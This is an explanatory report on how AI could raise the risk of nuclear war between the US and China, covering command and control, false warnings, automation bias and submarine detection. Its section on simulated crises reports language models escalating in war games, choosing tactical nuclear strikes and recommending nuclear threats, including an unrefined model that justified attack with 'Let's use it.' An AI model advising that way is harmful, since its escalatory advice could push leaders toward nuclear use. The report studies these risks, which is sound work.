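# US–China talks on AI and the risk of nuclear war

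## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI comes in

The United States and China have discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence on and off since 2023. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the two governments set up official talks on AI. Each country has nuclear weapons that can reach the other, and each is bringing AI into its armed forces. One fear is that AI could help start a nuclear war that neither government wants, most obviously by giving leaders false information in a crisis. How likely that is depends a good deal on how a state decides to use nuclear weapons and which parts of that process already rely on software.

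Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, computers, communications and procedures through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for this, according to the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could. US doctrine divides the work into five functions. Force management covers the upkeep of the weapons and the training and posting of their crews. Planning produces the options for using them. Situation monitoring gathers and assesses information on forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making is the review and consultation that ends in the leader's choice, and force direction carries that choice out. Monitoring, decision-making and force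 direction fill the half-hour crisis that most people picture. Force management and planning go on every day, and most of the AI that outsiders can identify is used in these two functions.

### What counts as AI

The word covers several sorts of software, which fail in different ways.

Rule-based systems follow if-then instructions that human experts wrote. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that states have used them in nuclear operations for decades. Airliners and nuclear power plants also rely on them. They are dependable in conditions the experts foresaw, but often do badly in new ones because they can only apply the rules they have.

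Engineers train a neural network to classify objects by showing it many labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. The network adjusts until it can correctly sort new ones, for example by telling a missile plume from a sunlit cloud or a mobile launcher from a lorry. An adversary can tamper with the training data, or craft an input that makes the network misidentify an object with high confidence. Horowitz and colleagues knew of no full remedy for such inputs. They also doubted that cautious government bureaucracies would hurry to put these tools into nuclear work.

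Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and can condense a hundred intelligence reports into a page or draft a plan. Horowitz and colleagues wrote before such models came into general use. Shanahan, writing in September 2025, found them too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those Shanahan considered, which weakens the objection somewhat but also makes officers more likely to use them.

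### From detection to launch

If one state launched a surprise nuclear attack on the other, its land-based intercontinental missiles would arrive in roughly 30 minutes. Missiles from a submarine near the target's coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes.

The shorter figure probably matters more to China than to the United States, because American submarines range across the Pacific while Chinese ones tend to stay near home. In July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, believe it was a JL-2, which can reach Alaska, Guam and Hawaii from waters near China but not the continental United States. The Pentagon thinks the longer-range JL-3 has already replaced it on patrol. A missile fired from waters near China at the continental United States would be in the air for nearly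 as long as a land-based one.

First, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the rocket motors, and large ground radars later find the missiles themselves. The best public figures for how long this takes concern China. The U.S. Department of Defense writes in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) that Chinese satellites can "reportedly" detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. The radars can then corroborate the alert. Early warning is among the tasks that many states have long automated, according to Horowitz and colleagues, and better automation could let operators pick out a threat faster in a cluttered scene. A trained classifier would be the natural tool for that, but it is not publicly known whether the United States or China relies on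 one in its missile-warning system.

Officers at the warning centre then have to judge whether the signal is real, how many missiles there are and where they will land. Conventional programs can use physics to compute the missiles' paths. Whether an attack makes sense is harder to judge, and officers may draw on much wider material, such as what the other side's forces did last week or what its leaders said that morning. AI is already used on this kind of material. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses computer vision to find objects in military imagery, and US agencies are trying out language models for general office and analytical tasks. Shanahan worries that text a language model wrote for an unrelated purpose could pass unlabelled into an assessment that nuclear planners use, and that senior decision-makers would then not know AI had shaped what they were reading.

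Next the leader confers with commanders and advisers, who describe the attack and the available responses. A decision-support system, which summarises, predicts or recommends while a person formally decides, could rank those responses or forecast the enemy's next step. AI may also already have helped planners develop the responses, which are drawn up long in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) writes that AI can make the nuclear enterprise more efficient in areas including operational planning and predictive maintenance, but warns that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning.

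Neither government publishes a timetable for this conference, but its maximum length can be roughly estimated. If an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the conference can last about a quarter of an hour. This allows four minutes for the alert, five for officers to assess it and reach the leader, and five for the order to travel, crews to act on it and their own missiles to leave the silos. With the same allowances, a submarine-launched missile leaves one minute if its flight takes 15 minutes and none if it takes 10. The five-minute allowances are illustrative, but no plausible figures would leave much time in the submarine case. The shortage of time is why faster software appeals to military planners, and why SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, worries that pressure for faster reactions may raise the risk of miscalculation.

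If the leader decides to fire, the order goes out in code with proof that it is genuine, which crews check before they launch. This authentication uses ordinary cryptography and doesn't need a neural network. Horowitz and colleagues think automation could help transmit an order after an attack has damaged communications. They also consider the possibility that a state might automate the launch itself, or threaten to, to coerce its rivals. The human-control pledge of November 2024 most plainly addresses this last case.

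In some scenarios, however, leaders would have days or weeks to make a nuclear decision, Shanahan notes. A war over Taiwan that began with conventional weapons could be one of them. With more time, people are better able to question the advice they receive, but they may also see more AI-written summaries and forecasts.

### The two arsenals

The US nuclear stockpile is about six times the size of China's. Breaking Defense (2025), a trade publication, cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate of around 3,700 US warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimates that China had about 620 in January 2026, and Kristensen and colleagues estimated approximately 600 in July. The second estimate does little to confirm the first, since largely the same people produced both. Better confirmation comes from the U.S. Department of Defense, which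 has its own intelligence sources and reported a total in the low 600s through 2024. The Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

The US and Russian arsenals differ from China's far more in readiness than in size. The United States and Russia each have over 1,700 warheads deployed with their forces, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper summarising SIPRI's 2026 figures. Kristensen and Korda think China may have deployed up to 34. The rest of China's warheads are thought to be stored separately from the missiles that would carry them. Worldwide, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The estimates have become less certain since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired and the exchange of official data under it stopped.

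In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may object, but the president does not need their consent or that of Congress. China has published no equivalent rule. Outside analysts generally infer that a launch order would have to come from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military decision-making body, and in practice from Xi, who chairs it. How many others would take part is unknown, and the likely participants keep changing. According to the Department of Defense, one of the commission's two vice chairmen was reportedly detained in March 2025, and the head of its political department had been suspended since November 2024.

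American war plans have long included options for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. US officers usually call this launch under attack. The options exist because land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations, and a president who waited might lose them. The president does not have to fire, and submarines at sea would survive to strike back later. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

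China promised at its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated the promise in a government white paper in November 2025. For most of the time since 1964, its forces matched that policy. China kept a small arsenal with the warheads in storage. It planned to absorb a nuclear attack and reply with whatever survived, so its leaders would not have needed to decide how to respond within half an hour.

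Since 2020 China has built some 320 silos for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). The US Department of Defense reports that China has probably made progress towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is much the same as launch on warning. The department cites three developments. China launched two more early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. In December 2024 its forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as such a counterstrike would require. They have also likely loaded more than 100 of the new silos with missiles.

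China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles, but it has only an estimated 34 deployed warheads, too few to arm them all, and missiles without warheads cannot carry out a nuclear counterstrike. Kristensen and Korda say that some silo missiles may carry warheads during exercises, though this is unconfirmed, and that the warning system is still under development. Corruption has also done some damage, such as the malfunctioning silo lids that the Department of Defense mentions. The evidence suggests that China is building the means to launch on warning and has practised parts of the procedure, but does not yet keep most of its force ready for it.

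No first use and launch on warning are compatible in principle, since a state that fires after its enemy has fired did not go first. But a government that launches on warning acts on sensor data before any warhead has exploded. If the warning is false, the government breaks its pledge by accident. China's no-first-use policy therefore offers less protection against a mistake than it did when China planned to retaliate only after being hit.

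Experts disagree about why China is building up its nuclear forces. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, explains the buildup as a response to American missile defences and to American weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles before launch. On this account, Chinese leaders still want a reliable ability to strike back, as they always have, but have concluded that the old force no longer provides it. Some US officials and analysts see an attempt to match the United States or to coerce China's neighbours. The Department of Defense takes a position between the two. It judges that Beijing probably wants its nuclear weapons to discourage outsiders from joining a conventional war, and that this makes unintended escalation over Taiwan more likely. For the role of AI, China's motive matters less than the fact that a second government is preparing to make nuclear decisions in minutes.

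### What is known about AI on each side

The American evidence consists mostly of official statements of intent. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would remain subordinate to human authority; Shanahan quotes the testimony. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and control and integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. In these remarks, neither officer named a particular AI system or the task it would perform.

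In 2022 the Pentagon published a strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to connect the sensors and commanders of all the armed services. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI is central to the part of the strategy meant to make sense of incoming data, and that one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control with the rest. This suggests that information AI has sorted for conventional commanders could end up on the same network as nuclear information, though that is an inference about where the plan leads. The plan is also behind schedule. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still recommending that the Pentagon devise a framework to guide the spending and measure progress.

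Independent experts disagree about AI's present role in nuclear systems, mostly because they differ on what counts as direct use. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command-and-control systems or its formal decision procedures. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI already contributes to the development and operation of many such systems. They are referring to support work such as predicting when a part will fail, running training simulators and routinely monitoring the forces, rather than targeting, launch authority or advice in a crisis. Shanahan considers it all but certain that AI will arrive indirectly, through intelligence and conventional systems. Both accounts are compatible with considerable use of AI in the work surrounding nuclear decisions and little or none in the decisions themselves. But Kristensen and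 Korda write that the limit to support functions "is assumed", and secrecy leaves them few means of checking.

China discloses less about its nuclear forces than the United States does, but *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both governments as opaque on this subject. China's November 2025 white paper, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, says the country is improving its strategic early warning and its command and control, which could mean new satellites or new software. The US Department of Defense reports a related use of automation. The Chinese military is fielding satellites in low orbit that detect and track objects automatically. The Department says they are for following US and allied forces and does not link them to nuclear warning. Omissions from the Department's report are weak evidence, however. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed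 Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) explains that the nuclear section shrank because the Department now prints mainly new information and no longer repeats older assessments.

Beyond this, claims about AI in Chinese nuclear command and control are inferences, and the best of them start from incentives. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state will find risky automation more attractive the more it fears losing its second-strike force, the nuclear weapons it expects to survive an attack and use in reply. According to Zhang, that fear drives China's buildup. China is new to launch on warning and may face submarine-launched missiles that arrive in 15 minutes, so it has good reason to want software that speeds up its assessment of a warning. A ruling party that insists on absolute control of its army, however, is unlikely to hand a launch decision to a machine. Both arguments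 are plausible, but neither shows what China has installed, so American planners have to guess. Chinese planners reading Strategic Command's brief statements are not much better off. Shanahan thinks the guessing could itself be dangerous, because a belief that a rival has reduced human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilising even if it is wrong.

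## How AI could turn a false warning or bad advice into nuclear use

An AI system could help start a nuclear war even if it controls no weapons and a person decides whether to use them. It could lead officers to believe that missiles are on the way when none are. It could also give a leader such a poor account of a real crisis that using nuclear weapons looks like the sensible choice.

A false warning is most dangerous in a country that is ready to launch on warning, as the United States is and China may soon be, because that country could fire its missiles before anyone found the mistake. Bad advice could also do harm gradually during a conventional war.

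### What stopped earlier false alarms

Warning systems gave false alarms long before anyone considered adding neural networks to them. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. After six minutes, satellites had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate. The false alarm came from a training tape that simulated an attack, which a technician had put into a computer in live use.

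New procedures kept training tapes off the main system, but false warnings continued. On 3 June 1980, one set off an emergency conference call to assess the threat. Three days later, computers at NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which then ran US bombers and land-based missiles, produced almost the same data, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day. Officers dealt with the second warning without a conference call, but some crews had already scrambled and started their engines. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that the secretary of defense told President Jimmy Carter to be prepared for another false alert but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis. A senior State Department adviser wrote at the time that such alerts "are not a rare occurrence". The archive traces the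 false warnings of 1979 and 1980 to computer tests and worn-out chips.

In the best-known case, a Soviet satellite warning system reported in September 1983 that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed the word "launch", and the system gave the warning its highest confidence rating. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had what he later called a funny feeling in his gut and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, as Horowitz and colleagues recount. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

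In 1979 an independent sensor showed that the alarm was false. In 1983 the decision depended on the doubt of one officer, Petrov, and a different officer might have believed the alarm. Petrov had some reason for doubt, since an attack on a country with thousands of warheads was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Software that only classifies heat signatures could not take that into account.

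### How much an alarm should count

Real attacks are so rare that a 50% chance that the attack is real would be far too high an estimate for most alarms, though it may sound low for one with the highest confidence rating.

In an invented example, the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99.9% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack. These figures are optimistic. One false alarm in 10,000 days is about one every 27 years, but NORAD had at least three serious ones in seven months.

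Now imagine a billion such days. An attack comes on 1,000 of them, and the system detects 999. On the remaining days it gives about 100,000 false alarms. So 999 alarms out of roughly 101,000 are real, which is about 1%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0099

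A second warning system can make alarms much more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it detects 998 of the 999 real attacks but repeats only about 10 of the 100,000 false alarms. When both systems sound an alarm, the attack is real 998 times out of 1,008, or 99%. This is why officers check a satellite's alert against radar.

The jump from 1% to 99% depends on the errors being unrelated. If whatever fooled one system also fools the other, the second alarm adds little:

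| Share of the first system's false alarms that the second also gives for the same reason | Chance of a real attack when both sound |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| All | 1% |

The second row is the most worrying because two systems that share only one false alarm in a hundred would look independent in almost any test. Yet if both warned of an attack, the warning would be no more likely to be true than false.

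AI could create such an overlap in several ways. Engineers might feed satellite and radar data into a single model that produces one combined judgement, so a fault in the model would affect both. They might build two separate classifiers but train them on the same simulated attacks, and both would then inherit any errors in the simulations. Developers have to rely partly on simulations and test launches because nobody has recordings of a real large-scale nuclear attack. Or two analysts might send reports that seem to agree because the same language model drafted them. An officer who receives the results may see two confirmations and be unable to tell that they come from one source.

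The answer also depends heavily on what leaders believed before the alarm. With these error rates, Petrov's estimate of 50% would have been correct for someone who began the day thinking that the chance of an attack was one in 10,000. For a leader who began at one in 1,000, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan, a single alarm from the same system would mean a 91% chance of attack.

Bad advice could make a leader more likely to believe a false warning. A language model might summarise a week of intelligence in a way that makes routine troop movements sound like preparations for war. The summary alone would not start a conflict, but it might raise the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from one in a million to one in 1,000. A false alarm that should then have raised the estimate to only 1% would instead raise it to 91%.

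### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Both governments rely on human judgement to stop a false warning or bad advice from leading to nuclear use. The main reason to doubt that this will always work is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Horowitz and colleagues also describe flight-simulator experiments in which people with very good but imperfect automation made more mistakes than people without it. Those with automation missed problems that it had not flagged, and they followed it even when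 their training suggested that the plane was in danger.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China, looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from features such as wing and tail shape whether each plane was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished its testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right.

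Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the probability of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little, and 16% for those with the most. Participants were also more likely to switch in harder rounds.

Half the advice was correct, so many participants were right to switch, and switching alone does not show automation bias. Participants were not especially deferential to machines either. When the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, they switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI. They switched more often for the AI only when the adviser was described as still in training.

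Kahn and Horowitz later ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and this time counted how often people took wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to expose a mistake, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

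Kahn and colleagues also report that in about 45% of rounds, in both groups, the AI was right and the participant did not switch. They interpret this as algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of machines. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number of rounds they analysed is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the 45% includes many rounds in which the participant's first answer was already correct.

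The result for wrong advice is more solid and fairly encouraging. Officer cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to be misled, and they gave more weight to whether the adviser had been properly tested. The experiment cannot show that training was the cause, since the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later. An 8% failure rate is also still worrying when the advice concerns a missile attack. The cadets could check the AI against a picture in front of them, but a warning officer looking at a processed alert may have nothing comparable.

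### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with aircraft pictures show how people treat advice. Researchers have also used war games to study what advice a language model might give, and the early results caused some alarm.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated 14 days of interaction between eight fictional countries, all run by copies of the same model. Each day, a country could choose among 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The study tested five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and an unrefined version of GPT-4) in three scenarios, which began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack. It ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

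All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. Tension sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that predicted these jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear strike, and strikes made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat took. The unrefined GPT-4, which had not had the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm, once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." It chose nuclear action about 7% of the time.

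These models are long obsolete, so the rates are only of historical interest. But the large gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that a model's later training can matter more than its general ability.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a more elaborate game. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, across scenarios such as a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Nine games had no stated deadline, and in the other twelve the models knew when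 the game would end.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use against forces on the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats seldom worked, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear actions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action short of all-out war, but a rule changed the choice to all-out war. The rule occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident or a misunderstood order.

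GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won 75% when there was. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may behave quite differently under time pressure. This is plausible, and would be important if it were true of AI advisers in a real crisis. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios.

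The rules also explain much of the violence. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more extreme action, in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. A player who conceded something could only fall behind. Some instructions also encouraged escalation. One leader was given a high tolerance for risk, and players in some scenarios were told that the opportunity might not come again. A person playing to win, and knowing that nobody would die, might well have escalated too, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence of what the same models would recommend to a president.

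A third study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), involved no contest and instead posed 151 written scenarios to eight models. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on language-model systems for the US military. Four of the models were American (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) and four were Chinese (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3). Half the scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis, and the rest concerned arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing which country needed advice and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, which gave about 380,000 responses.

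In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers recommending either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so country of origin is a poor guide to how often a model recommends nuclear threats or use.

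The models' answers were also inconsistent, with all five runs of the same escalation prompt agreeing only 43% of the time. For about a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The advice also varied by country. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and 10% of the advice to the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and good advice might reflect them. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect. It raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change in the other five models.

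GPT-5.2 took part in both 2026 studies, so their results can be roughly compared. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its benchmark answers. Repetition explains some of the difference. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in 28% of such games. The rest probably comes from the rules and the deadlines. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was about as restrained as in the benchmark. There were too few of those games to give this match much weight, but it suggests that the 95% figure reflects Payne's game more than the models.

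None of the three studies involves a real adviser or a real leader. In Rivera's and Payne's games, the models acted as heads of government, a role no state proposes to give them. The benchmark is closer to advice, but its questions are multiple-choice and allow no follow-up. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the options in a small sample of escalation prompts, the models did so 19% of the time, usually to combine options or attach conditions to one. A military would also add its own instructions and classified documents to a model, and the resulting system might behave differently from any public model. Newer models have already replaced several of those tested.

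The three studies also did not put people through the same exercise, so they cannot show that models are more dangerous than human advisers. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and others, cited by both Payne and Jensen, did make that comparison, in a US–China war game without nuclear options. It found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts and that the models' choices shifted with the details of the scenario. Jensen and colleagues leave to future research whether a model's tendencies change what people decide. People sometimes follow wrong advice about aircraft, and models sometimes recommend nuclear threats, but nobody has measured how often a national leader would act on such a recommendation.

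The games do show that a model can give opposite answers to the same question on the same day. A staff officer who asks once and passes a confident answer up the chain of command will not know that another run might have produced the opposite.

### The case that AI would make warning safer

The case for more AI in early warning starts from the same history. A technician caused the false alarm of 1979 by loading the wrong tape, and worn-out chips caused those of 1980. A program that compared every alert with the raw satellite data could have reported within seconds, before any crew boarded a bomber, that no satellite had detected a rocket. On 6 June 1980 it could also have flagged that the apparent attack was nearly identical to the false one three days earlier.

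People also make mistakes by ignoring machines, so automation bias is not the only risk. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. A tired officer may not judge a faint signal better than a well-tested classifier.

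The potential gain is large. Suppose that, in the example above, better software cut false alarms from one in 10,000 days to one in a million without missing more attacks. Leaders would face a hundredth as many false alarms, each a chance to make a fatal mistake. If software also let officers assess an alert in one minute instead of five, the leader would have four more minutes to ask questions. A submarine-launched missile might otherwise leave almost none. Horowitz and colleagues take the risks of automation seriously, but think that many uses of it in nuclear operations could increase reliability, prevent accidents and allow more time in a crisis. Automation has already made airliners and nuclear power plants safer.

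A language model could also help if officers asked it to argue against the obvious conclusion. It could list innocent explanations for an alert, or search the record for similar false alarms faster than any staff could. The benchmark gives some support for this, since every model tested nearly always avoided recommending nuclear use.

This is a strong case, and it seems right on the narrow point of spotting faults, but it is weaker as a general argument for handing more of the assessment to AI.

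The comparison with airliners is limited because engineers can improve an autopilot by studying a vast number of real flights, while a missile-warning model will encounter a real nuclear attack once at most. Nobody can therefore measure how well it detects one. Even if software reduced false alarms a hundredfold, nobody could test the claim that it would do so "without missing more attacks". This matters because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the system harder to trigger, which also makes it more likely to miss an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, argues that nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on command and must never launch by mistake, but that no organisation can fully guarantee both. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground will be tempted to accept more false alarms.

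Better software may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. If false alarms in the example fell to one in a million, a single alarm would mean a 50% chance of attack instead of 1%. Officers would be right to take it more seriously, but they would have had little practice in doubting alarms. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The West Point results suggest that training can offset some of this, but the armed forces would have to keep staging convincing false alarms for operators who might serve a whole career without seeing a false alarm outside training.

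If AI software speeds up the assessment of a warning, planners might use the minutes saved to give the leader longer to think, or they might use the faster assessment to justify launching sooner.

It would probably be safest to use AI to detect false alarms but not to confirm attacks. A separate program, built by a different team on different data, could look for signs that an alert is false while satellites and radars kept reporting independently. If the program wrongly cast doubt on a real attack, it would delay the response. The United States could tolerate that delay fairly easily because its submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. China can count on fewer weapons surviving a first strike, and its leaders may think that waiting is too dangerous.

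## How AI outside the nuclear chain could bring on a nuclear crisis

In November 2024, the US and China pledged to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Even if both governments honour that pledge, AI used for other purposes, such as hunting submarines, breaking into computer networks or flying drones near Taiwan, could lead to a crisis in which they face that decision. So could an AI accident at a private company.

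### Hidden weapons that may not stay hidden

A government that expects its second-strike force to survive can wait in a crisis. Much of that confidence comes from hiding missiles in submarines or on lorries that move around. AI might weaken that confidence by searching sonar recordings and satellite images far faster than human analysts can. If China's leaders believed that the United States could find most of their hidden missiles, they might disperse them early in a crisis, fully adopt launch on warning or abandon their no-first-use policy. American officers could mistake early dispersal for preparations to attack, and launch on warning would leave less time to catch a false alarm.

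Even before the current generation of AI, some Chinese strategists feared that an American first strike might destroy all of China's nuclear forces, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018). Carnegie's *Tides of Change* (2018) adds that missile submarines expose Chinese nuclear weapons to conventional attack outside China's territory for the first time, including by uncrewed craft, and that this could increase the pressure on Beijing to reconsider its policy of no first use.

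An article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s, but two detailed studies contradict this.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) calculates how long ten American attack submarines would take to find five Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea near China. It assumes, in the Americans' favour, that they know which fifth of the area each target is in, never raise a false alarm, always detect a target within 10 kilometres and meet no resistance. If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they moved, the Americans would need about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding any particular one, and would have about a 10% chance of finding all five within 60 days.

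The standard formula for a random search gives nearly the same figures. The chance of finding one submarine within *t* days is 1 − e^(−t/T), where *T* is the number of days a complete sweep would take. If AI doubled the detection range to 20 kilometres, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise to about 45%, and at 40 kilometres to about 90%.

Stefanick gives several reasons to doubt that AI will extend the range so far. Submarines are getting quieter, and in published tests neural networks still do worse when the signal is weak compared with the background noise. A search also involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine, so operators have to make the software less sensitive or false alarms will overwhelm them, as in missile warning. The defender can use AI too, has fixed sensors and years of recordings from its own waters,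 and can play fake submarine noises. A disarming strike also requires knowing every submarine's position at the same moment, so the hunters would have to keep tracking the first one they found until they had found the last.

American submarines are even harder to find because they patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Stefanick considers a fleet of underwater drones that would trail them in relays, each passing the target to the next. If the drones could signal across a distance of 10 kilometres, covering just 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, with many more in transit or under repair.

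Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed a wider set of technologies, including quantum sensors, and reached a similar conclusion. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without making a sound, would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The review relied on unclassified research, so a secret advance could prove this wrong.

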